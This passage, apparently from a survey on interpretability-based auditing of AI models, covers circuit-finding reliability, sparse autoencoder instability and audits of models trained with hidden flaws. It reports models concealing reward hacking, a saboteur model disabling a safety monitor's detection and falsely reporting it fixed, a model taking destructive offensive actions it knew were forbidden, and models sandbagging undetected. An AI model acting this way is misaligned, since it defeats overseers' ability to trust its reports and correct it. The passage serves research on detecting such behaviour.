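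Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how far this distorts the scores. When they noised each group by itself, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, so the heads that normally perform the task looked far less important. They then held later components at their original values so that these could not compensate. The name movers' effect rose to 1.16, while the backups' fell to 0.60. They compare the problem to a philosophical puzzle in which Suzy's rock breaks a bottle, but Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later if she had not thrown hers.

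An analyst has to decide which components to hold fixed, and holding all of them fixed is not always best. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also trained a method that searches for circuits by testing sets of heads together. Holding every later head fixed during training made the circuits worse on all their measures for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their tasks but worse in other respects.

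Removing a circuit may stop a behaviour only by damaging something the whole model needs, so the circuit's specificity has to be checked separately. On Qwen3, circuits found by EAP-IG, a popular method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching, were among the best at disrupting the target behaviour on four of five tasks. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtracted the average damage to the other tasks, the circuits' overall score was negative on three tasks. The method tended to select the same attention heads whatever the task.

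Backup paths are especially a problem when auditing a system that changes, because a path that is only a backup in version *t* might become the main path in version *t*+1. An auditor who left it out of the first explanation would have no reason to look for it.

Even without a dormant path or a backup, replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its full range of output probabilities matched the full model's. For pairs of circuits of equal size, they compared these scores with how often each circuit gave the same answers as the full model on new prompts. On one task, they instead checked whether the answers were correct.

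Researchers ran four automatic methods for finding circuits on tasks already studied in real language models. When they replaced activations with those from other prompts, the circuit that did worse on new prompts got the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs lowered performance by at most about two percentage points on average. Replacing activations with zeros made the scores far more misleading. In a separate experiment with deliberately altered circuits, one task required the model to fill in a year later than the one in the prompt. On that task, switching to zeros raised the error rate from 4.4% of pairs to 53.4%, and each wrong choice lowered performance by about 26 points on average.

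Geng and colleagues then picked 100 cases where the wrong choice persisted on new prompts, and put back some of the original signals from the full model. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the replaced groups of signals was enough. This is good evidence that the altered inputs caused those errors. It does not show that they cause 96% of all such errors, because the researchers chose the cases and tried up to 50 restorations for each. Their test of which circuit is really better also replaces everything outside the circuit, so it provides a second check under similar conditions but does not observe the mechanism directly.

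The same study shows that a published explanation can fail on most new prompts. The known circuit for the Mary and John task matched the full model's answers on 99% of new prompts, but the published circuit for completing the documentation of a Python function matched them on only 34%.

### What known answers add

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so researchers can only compare one imperfect test with another. They can avoid this problem by building a model whose circuit they know in advance. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes one such model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to do the Mary and John task with a circuit they had specified. The rest of the benchmark uses four ordinary language models and tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

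For the model with a known circuit, the score is the probability that a connection inside the true circuit ranks above a connection outside it. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The table compares these scores with CMD on two tasks whose true circuits are unknown.

| How the method ranks connections | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, Mary and John task: CMD (lower is better) | Llama-3.1, arithmetic: CMD (lower is better) |
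|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Patches each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | not tested |
| Estimates the effect of patching (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Estimates it in several steps (EAP-IG-activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Patching each connection separately gave the best faithfulness score (CMD) in the table on GPT-2. On another model, whose circuit is known, it got the worst score for identifying the right connections, below even a random ranking. An auditor who had only the GPT-2 result would have trusted the method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have suffered because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, which can miss what happens when several change together.

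Known circuits are built deliberately and may be simpler than the circuits that ordinary training produces, so a method that passes on a known circuit could still do worse on a real one. Geng and colleagues found fewer wrong choices among automatically discovered circuits on models with known circuits than on ordinary language models (8.7% of pairs against 18.0%, with replacements from other prompts).

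Teams have since improved on MIB's first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the benchmark. One team combined several circuit-finding methods and raised the best CPR for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task from 2.30 to 2.43. Another team dropped connections whose effect changed sign from one sample of the data to another, and did especially well on CMD. There was no overall winner, because the best method depended on which score was used.

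### Finding the circuit and finding what it computes

A circuit shows where a computation happens but does not by itself show what the computation is. An auditor might know exactly which heads and connections a model uses for addition and still not know whether it carries a one, looks up the answer or does something else. To find out, the auditor has to recover the variables in the computation, and MIB tests this separately with interchange interventions.

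The difference is clearest in arithmetic. On Llama-3.1, the best methods found circuits with a CMD of 0.00, a nearly perfect score. But when Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in the same model, their best method matched the program on only 54% of swaps on average, and on 65% in the best layer. On the smaller Gemma-2, the results were no better than chance. The model may represent the carry in a form the method cannot detect, or it may not use a carry at all, in which case the textbook explanation of addition would be wrong for this model no matter how good the circuit is.

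Other variables were easier to find. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers guessed that a model first works out the position of the right answer, then retrieves the letter there. On Llama-3.1, their best method matched the program on 77% of swaps for the position and 94% for the letter, averaged over layers.

Distributed alignment search learns which directions in the activations match a variable the analyst has already named, so it is most useful to an auditor who already suspects what the model is computing. Sparse autoencoders don't need a variable named in advance, which makes them attractive for finding computations the auditor didn't expect. But in MIB, their features were generally no better than the model's raw activations for recovering a known variable.

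More flexible methods can get higher scores, but a higher score may not mean a better explanation. In the 2025 competition, one team let the method combine activations in more complicated ways, and its average score on Llama-3.1 rose from 58% to 70% for the variable representing a city's country. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method may be able to find almost any variable, including one that the model does not have. For example, the method could compute the carry from the digits itself, which would make it look as if the model had computed it. Running the method on an untrained model would be a sensible control, since a high score there would show that the method can find variables the model has not learned.

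MIB's tests of variables also leave out every example that the model gets wrong. This makes sense for studying how a model does a task, but an auditor looking for misbehaviour has to explain the failures too, and a high score on these tests is no evidence that a method can do that.

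## Do repeated analyses of the same model give the same explanation?

Before attributing a new circuit to an update, an auditor needs to know how much explanations vary when the model has not changed. Researchers have found quite different circuits in the same model by drawing a new sample of prompts or changing a setting of the analysis, and different features by training the same sparse autoencoder from a different random start.

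### How much a circuit depends on the prompts

The usual way to compare two circuits is to count the connections, or edges, that they share. The Jaccard index divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two circuits have 20 edges each and share 12. Together they contain 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 different edges, so the index is 12/28, or about 0.43, even though each circuit shares 60% of its edges with the other. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits.

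Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like a poll result. A typical method scores each edge on every prompt, averages the scores and keeps the highest-scoring edges. The averages depend on which prompts the analyst used, and a small difference in them can change which edges are kept. If the lowest-scoring edge kept averages 0.101 and the next one 0.099, a few new prompts could reverse their order and produce a different circuit.

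The scores vary a lot. In GPT-2, where the researchers had enough compute to measure each edge's effect exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect. With EAP, the faster method that estimates the effect of patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

To see how this affects whole circuits, the researchers used bootstrap resampling. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one and putting each back after drawing it, so some prompts appear more than once in a new dataset and about a third are missing. They searched for the circuit again on each dataset. They also tried fresh datasets from the same source and paraphrases of the prompts. The models were GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the tasks were the Mary and John sentences, subject–verb agreement, and filling in a later year.

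| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Fresh dataset from the same source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An index of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives a different answer from the full model. An error of 0.440 is very high, and an auditor would probably reject many of these circuits as unfaithful before considering their stability. The error for paraphrases is low partly because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, and on that task circuits in one of the Llama models had errors of around 75%.

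Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. None of the averages in the table is that high. They also point out that the index counts every edge equally, so a circuit could score low even if its most important edges are stable and only the less important ones change from sample to sample.

An auditor can use the same procedure to judge whether an update changed the model. Suppose circuits from repeated analyses of version *t* have an average index of 0.56 when compared with each other, and 0.53 when compared with circuits from version *t*+1. The update may have changed nothing, because circuits from different versions differ little more than circuits from repeated analyses of version *t*. If the comparison between versions averaged 0.10, while repeated analyses of each version still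 averaged 0.56, the auditor would have good evidence of a change.

### When two analysts choose different settings

Bootstrap resampling keeps the method the same, but two auditors working separately might also choose different methods. On the year task, Méloux and colleagues searched for a circuit in the instruction-tuned version of Llama with seven combinations of settings. Six of the circuits had almost the same error, 19% or 20%. Yet one of these six had 28 edges and another had 10, and the two shared only 3, for an index of 0.09. The difference in size explains part of the low score, because the index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the whole smaller one. But it does not explain why 7 of the smaller circuit's 10 edges were missing from the larger one. An auditor who judged the two circuits by their error would have had no reason to prefer either.

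Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied this problem on a much larger scale. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation that includes a description of the system's general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible descriptions. The study varied seven analysis choices, including the circuit-finding method, the kind of ablation, the faithfulness metric and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software, and Mahale preregistered the analysis plan.

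The analyses examined how GPT-2 handles the Mary and John sentences. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required score. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether few or many components take part. The "flip rate" is the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. For example, if six of ten analyses give "early" and four give "late", 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 53%.

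Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common statement, made in 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on many components in early layers. The second most common, made in 28%, was that it depends on a few components in late layers. Agreeing on a single faithfulness metric lowered the flip rate more than agreeing on any other choice, but only to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. Size also affects the structural comparison, in which the median pair had a Jaccard index of 0.04. About 18% of the pairs compared a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, and such a pair cannot score above 0.001. Auditors who agreed on a size beforehand would therefore disagree much less than the overall flip rate suggests, though still on more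 than a quarter of pairs.

Controlling for circuit size reversed the comparison with chance. Mahale built random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones, and at first the random circuits looked more stable, with a flip rate of 67.7%. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model, so all such circuits lead to the same statement. Among circuits of the same size, the random ones had a flip rate of 42.3%, compared with 27.5% for the discovered ones. Circuit discovery finds something real about the model, but not reliably enough for two analysts to be confident that they would file the same statement.

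Circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. To test this, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right and wrong. Raw agreement can mislead here. Two circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement we would expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015. Knowing which prompts one circuit got right told an analyst almost nothing about which prompts another would get right.

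This result is less serious than it sounds, because the smallest circuits were right on only about half of the prompts, and an auditor would not accept them as explanations anyway. Kappa was also below 0.05 for the larger circuits, which were right on up to 95% of prompts, but these made few mistakes to compare. Two accurate circuits can still fail on different prompts, which is a concern for an auditor who wants to explain a model's failures.

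The study covers one small model and one task, and gives every combination of settings equal weight, although real analysts would favour some over others. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on another small model, Pythia-160M, but has not yet done so.

### Features that one run finds and another misses

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Their training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a model's activations had one natural set of features, two autoencoders trained with different seeds should find roughly the same set.

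Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had about 33,000 features and were trained on the same eight billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order, so only the random seed differed. Each feature has an encoder direction, which the autoencoder uses to detect the feature, and a decoder direction, which it uses to rebuild the activations. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its best available counterpart in the other, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

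By this standard, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The researchers then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the features in each of the nine appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Both autoencoders had a feature for adverbs such as "often" and "frequently", with a similarity of 0.97.

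These figures matter most for an audit that tries to rule something out. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers verify that "a model will never lie". An auditor who finds no deception feature in one autoencoder can't conclude much if training with another seed would have revealed thousands of features the first missed. Finding a deception feature is better evidence, since the auditor can test it by intervening on it, even if it doesn't appear with other seeds.

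The amount of overlap depends on how researchers build and train the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap when the autoencoders were smaller, were trained for longer or used an older design that penalises the total strength of the active features. Earlier studies had reported more than 90% overlap on GPT-2, using smaller autoencoders of that design.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and measured how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most features appeared in either nearly all of the autoencoders or almost none, and the first group was larger.

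The stable features were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones. Automatically written descriptions more often linked stable features to phrases and broader meanings, and unstable features to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. Removing a set of stable features harmed the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

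An auditor who keeps only the stable features could miss rare behaviour, which may be what the auditor most needs to find. A feature that is active once in a million words would have almost no effect on average predictions, even if it mattered a great deal when it was active. Neither study tested whether features linked to dangerous behaviour are among the stable ones.

Changing the amount of training data has a similar effect to changing the seed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Those trained on 50 million tokens generally rebuilt the activations almost as well as the reference. Yet for one common design on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 29% of their features matched the reference under the same 0.7 standard, up from 2% at 5 million tokens.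 One weak match paired a feature that responded to medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code. An auditor who checked only how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations would not have noticed that the features differed.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

Some of this variation is noise, which more data or more exact methods would reduce. Some may also come from what statisticians call non-identifiability, where several explanations pass the same test no matter how much data the analyst collects.

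The previous section described a model in which two attention heads each carry the full plural signal. A circuit with only the first head can still predict "are" when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and so can a circuit with only the second. Testing more prompts won't help the analyst choose between these circuits, because both pass on every prompt.

Features can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an autoencoder represents "plural" by the direction (1, 0), "animal" by (0, 1) and "plural animal" by (1, 1). The activation (2, 1) is then

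$$2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1\,(1,0) + 1\,(1,1)$$

The first description uses "plural" and "animal", and the second uses "plural" and "plural animal". Both are exact and use two features, so a test based only on accuracy and the number of active features cannot distinguish between them. Barez and colleagues explain that this kind of ambiguity arises when the directions of features overlap, which they consider probably unavoidable in large language models. One remedy they describe is to retrain the model together with the autoencoder so that the directions stay far apart, but an auditor who did that would be explaining the retrained model instead of the original.

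An earlier paper by Méloux and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), argued that incompatible explanations can satisfy the field's own criteria equally well. They do not treat the unstable circuits in their later study as proof of this, because noise could produce some of the same instability. In GPT-2, the Jaccard scores sometimes formed separate clusters, as we would expect if several distinct circuits passed the test, but a few edges close to the cut-off could produce the same pattern.

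For features, the evidence suggests that more data helps but may not be enough. Ghosh and colleagues found more matches as they added data. They also proved that autoencoders trained on smaller and larger samples will eventually agree, but only under certain assumptions, including that every best solution contains the same features. Paulo and Belrose had already trained their Pythia autoencoders on 16 times as much data as the reference in that study, yet more than half of the features still differed between seeds.

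Researchers disagree about what this means for interpretability. One view is that the explanations only look different. In the 2026 paper *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which Mahale discusses, Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. Gerasimov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about features. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. In the same way, directions to any address in a city can be given as distances east and north, or as distances north-east and south-east.

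Mahale takes the opposite view, at least for audits. If different circuits were interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism, they should get the same prompts right, and the low kappa is evidence that they do not. In any case, Mahale argues, an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. Mahale proposes listing every set of choices a competent analyst could defend, running an analysis with each, and accepting a statement only if a large enough share of the analyses support it. Even the most lenient version of this rule requires 80% support, and the most common statement about GPT-2 had 41%.

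The two views conflict less than they seem to, partly because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs while Mahale varied the methods. It also matters what the auditor claims. In the example of the two heads, an auditor can correctly say that either head is enough to produce the behaviour. Saying that the model chooses "are" because of the first head leaves out the second, and would mislead an auditor who planned to remove the behaviour by removing the first. Barez and colleagues similarly advise researchers to present features as one valid approximate description among several. An auditor can use such a description to show that a mechanism exists, but not to rule out others.

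### A guarantee of stability

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to guarantee part of the stability that other methods lack. Its procedure can be added to any method that finds circuits from a set of examples. It makes 1,000 reduced copies of the dataset by deleting examples at random, and finds a circuit on each copy. In the main tests on images, it deleted each example with a probability of 60%. The procedure includes a component in the final circuit if it appears in more than 95% of the 1,000 circuits, and rules it out if it is absent from more than 95%. It leaves out any other component as uncertain.

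A short calculation shows why this produces a guarantee. Suppose someone replaces one image in the dataset. In 60% of the reduced copies, that image has been deleted anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. It can affect at most the other 40%. A component with 95% of the votes will therefore keep at least 95 − 40 = 55%, which is still a majority. With *r* changes, the chance that a copy omits all of them is $p^r$, where *p* is the probability of deleting an example. If the required share of votes is $\tau$, the majority is safe as long as

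$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r \leq \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

With $\tau$ at 0.95 and *p* at 0.6, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one image. Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged, with 99.9% confidence. But the calculation guarantees only that a majority will remain, not a 95% share. If an auditor reran the whole procedure on the edited dataset, the procedure might abstain on a component it had included before.

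A guarantee that covers more changes requires deleting more examples. To cover five changes with the same 95% rule, the procedure must delete about 89% of the examples from each copy, which leaves too few to find a good circuit unless the dataset is large. With larger datasets, the researchers obtained guarantees for up to 59 changes. Certification takes only about 2.4 times as long as finding one circuit in the ordinary way, because the runs can share most of their work.

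The certified circuits were also smaller. On the Mary and John sentences, the certified circuit for GPT-2 gave the right answer every time with 58% fewer edges than the ordinary one. In an image model trained to recognise objects, certified circuits were about half the size of ordinary ones and classified about 95% of their images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits. The components the procedure left out often responded to things that merely appear alongside the object, such as the wrist in pictures of digital watches.

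The accuracy figures for images are weaker evidence of faithfulness. On one set of deliberately difficult images, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full model only 7%. A circuit that succeeds where the model fails does not explain the failure well. The test also gave each circuit only images of its own object, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get a perfect score.

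The guarantee covers only changes to the examples. Two auditors who choose different metrics or kinds of ablation could certify different circuits. Certification also doesn't correct a consistent mistake in the underlying method. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that EAP-IG, the method used for the certified GPT-2 circuits, tended to select the same attention heads in another model whatever the task. A head that the method always selects would win nearly every vote, even if it had little to do with the behaviour.

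## How well do audits of unchanged models work, by people and by AI?

Two analysts who find different circuits in a model might still both discover that it behaves dangerously. To test whether auditors can find dangerous behavior, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, then ask people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. The model stays fixed during the test, and an auditor who fails is unlikely to do better with a system that keeps changing.

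### Planted flaws

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting weaknesses in a scoring system instead of doing what people want. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique from the 2025 study makes a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret in its replies may reveal it when writing as the user.

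Four teams are too few to compare auditing tools, and people who have learned the answer can't take the test again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them run more than 11,000 audits. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

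Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model had shown the behaviour in tests. Many models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some models only to imitate conversations without admissions, and trained others with the original admissions as examples of what to avoid as well.

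The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model and use one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and another AI model counted the audit as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which one was right. The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour.

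With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools don't look inside the model. The most successful one raised the success rate to 58.0%. It uses a second AI model to write many different openings, which the target continues as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. When the auditor had to write the openings itself, the technique did no better than chat, partly because the auditor didn't use it in two-thirds of the audits.

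Five other tools read or altered the model's activations. They included a sparse autoencoder and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Whether such tools beat ordinary questioning depended on how the researchers had trained the model being audited.

| How the model learned its behaviour | How it learned not to admit it | Average change in success rate with internal tools |
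|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation only | About zero |
| Documents | Imitation and examples to avoid | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and examples to avoid | −3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out overall. One tool lowered the overall success rate, to 22.3%. It added to the model's activations a pattern associated with honest answers. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time on those.

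Internal tools helped in some cases. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific legislation. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but two of the tools that use only the model's outputs did slightly better, with 15 each.

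The auditor did not always draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the tests' answers into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor saw them and still asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Extra evidence could also distract the auditor. When it received summaries of conversations generated by Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for probing a model's behaviour, it questioned the target about a third as often as before and succeeded slightly less often. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable auditors to make better use of their tools.

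These results may overstate how well audits find real flaws. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internals, while a flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out. The variation between rows in the table is a particular problem for self-modifying systems, because a system that retrains itself may change its training method. A tool that worked on one version could then be useless or even harmful on the next.

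### Can people and AI catch a saboteur together?

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, and added two harmless models for comparison. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of the saboteurs made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, then reported that the service was fixed.

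Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 scenarios. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

Petri's summaries and average scores clearly identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had also produced incriminating conversations with the other two and had nearly always scored them correctly, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. If five of 2,100 conversations scored 10 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest averaged 2, the overall average would be 2.02, barely different from that of a harmless model. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

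The test was small, with only five models. Someone who flipped a coin for each would get all five right about 3% of the time, though Bowman's evidence is strong enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. A more serious limitation is that the researchers didn't train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. One saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic. The audit used only what the models wrote and did, which may not be enough to catch a model that conceals its aims. In a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, which Sheshadri and colleagues discuss, auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

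### What internal evidence has changed before release

Developers also use internal methods on models without planted flaws. Anthropic describes some of this work in its system cards, the reports on safety tests that it publishes with new models. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, lists sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

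The later Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's system card reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. Behavioural tests had already shown the actions, so the internal evidence mainly changed the likely explanation. A model that mistakes a forbidden action for a permitted one needs different training from a model that represents the action as forbidden and takes it anyway. But a feature for wrongdoing might be active only because the situation involves wrongdoing, as when the model reads a crime novel. Researchers would have to intervene on the feature to find out whether it affects what the model does.

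To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 behaved better when it recognised a test, Anthropic suppressed the activation patterns that represent being tested, then repeated its automated audit. According to the result quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system's operator, while most other results changed little.

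The ordinary tests may have underestimated how often the model would help with misuse outside testing. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it may be just as suspicious of a real request. In that case, the intervention removed a safeguard that would normally be present. thezvi thought it should not be very difficult to find out which is right.

Auditors can't rely on the model's written reasoning to settle such questions. Anthropic reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that the model wrote significantly more often than earlier models about being tested. In Mythos 5, this awareness did not always appear in the text. The text can also be misleading. In one cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 took offensive actions on the real internet while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic then changed the model's input, rather than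 its activations, by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on the analysis.

Internal methods still have a supporting role in Anthropic's safety case. One of its risk reports lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of several kinds of evidence that a model could not undermine its own assessment. The others include tests of whether the model can carry out sabotage or hide messages in its text.

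### How reassuring is a clean result?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". The card points to an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, so the reassurance depends on that earlier judgement being right. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A self-modifying system might go through hundreds of versions. If an auditor compares each version with the one before, every audit could correctly report nothing new while repeating an error made in the first.

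The value of a clean result also depends on how often the audit finds a flaw when there is one. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a certain kind of flaw, and let *s* be the share of flawed models in which the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

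Suppose the probability *p* that a model has a flaw is 10% before an audit. If the audit's chance *s* of finding an existing flaw is 58%, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw to about 4.5%. If *s* is 22%, the average rate on the hardest group of models, the probability falls only to about 8%. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which rate applies.

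### AI systems that explain and repair other models

AI agents can run far more tests than people can. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. Another agent designs behavioural tests, 88% of which measured what they were supposed to.

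A more ambitious auditor would also explain what happens inside the model and correct it. In a January 2026 research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez gives the example of a doctor who asks a medical AI system whether a patient should have surgery, and then wants to know why it gave that answer. An AI agent turns the doctor's question into hypotheses about the model's internals and looks for the components responsible. If a component might represent either age or medical risk, the agent tests it on young patients with many risk factors and on old patients with few.

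A second AI model, the investigator, answers questions about the medical model's activations in plain language. Its developers train it on cases where they know the right answer. For example, they instruct a model to respond as Harry Potter, record its activations and train the investigator to identify the persona from them. Barez argues that people would then know which properties the investigator can detect reliably, though it might miss properties outside its training.

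Suppose the investigator reports that the patient's hair colour influenced the recommendation, and the doctor objects. In the example, the agent then permanently changes the medical model's weights by training it until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision. The agent asks the investigator again to confirm that the correction worked, but the training might only have hidden the influence from the investigator. A more independent check would be to change the hair colour in the patient's record and see whether the recommendation changes. The agenda does propose testing explanations by intervention elsewhere, and Barez presents the system as a plan, not a finished product. Every correction also produces a new version of the model, which would need to be audited again.

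Anthropic's automated researchers try to repair models without first explaining them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery of users' opinions and reward hacking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. Agents could see each other's results and build on each other's code.

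The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

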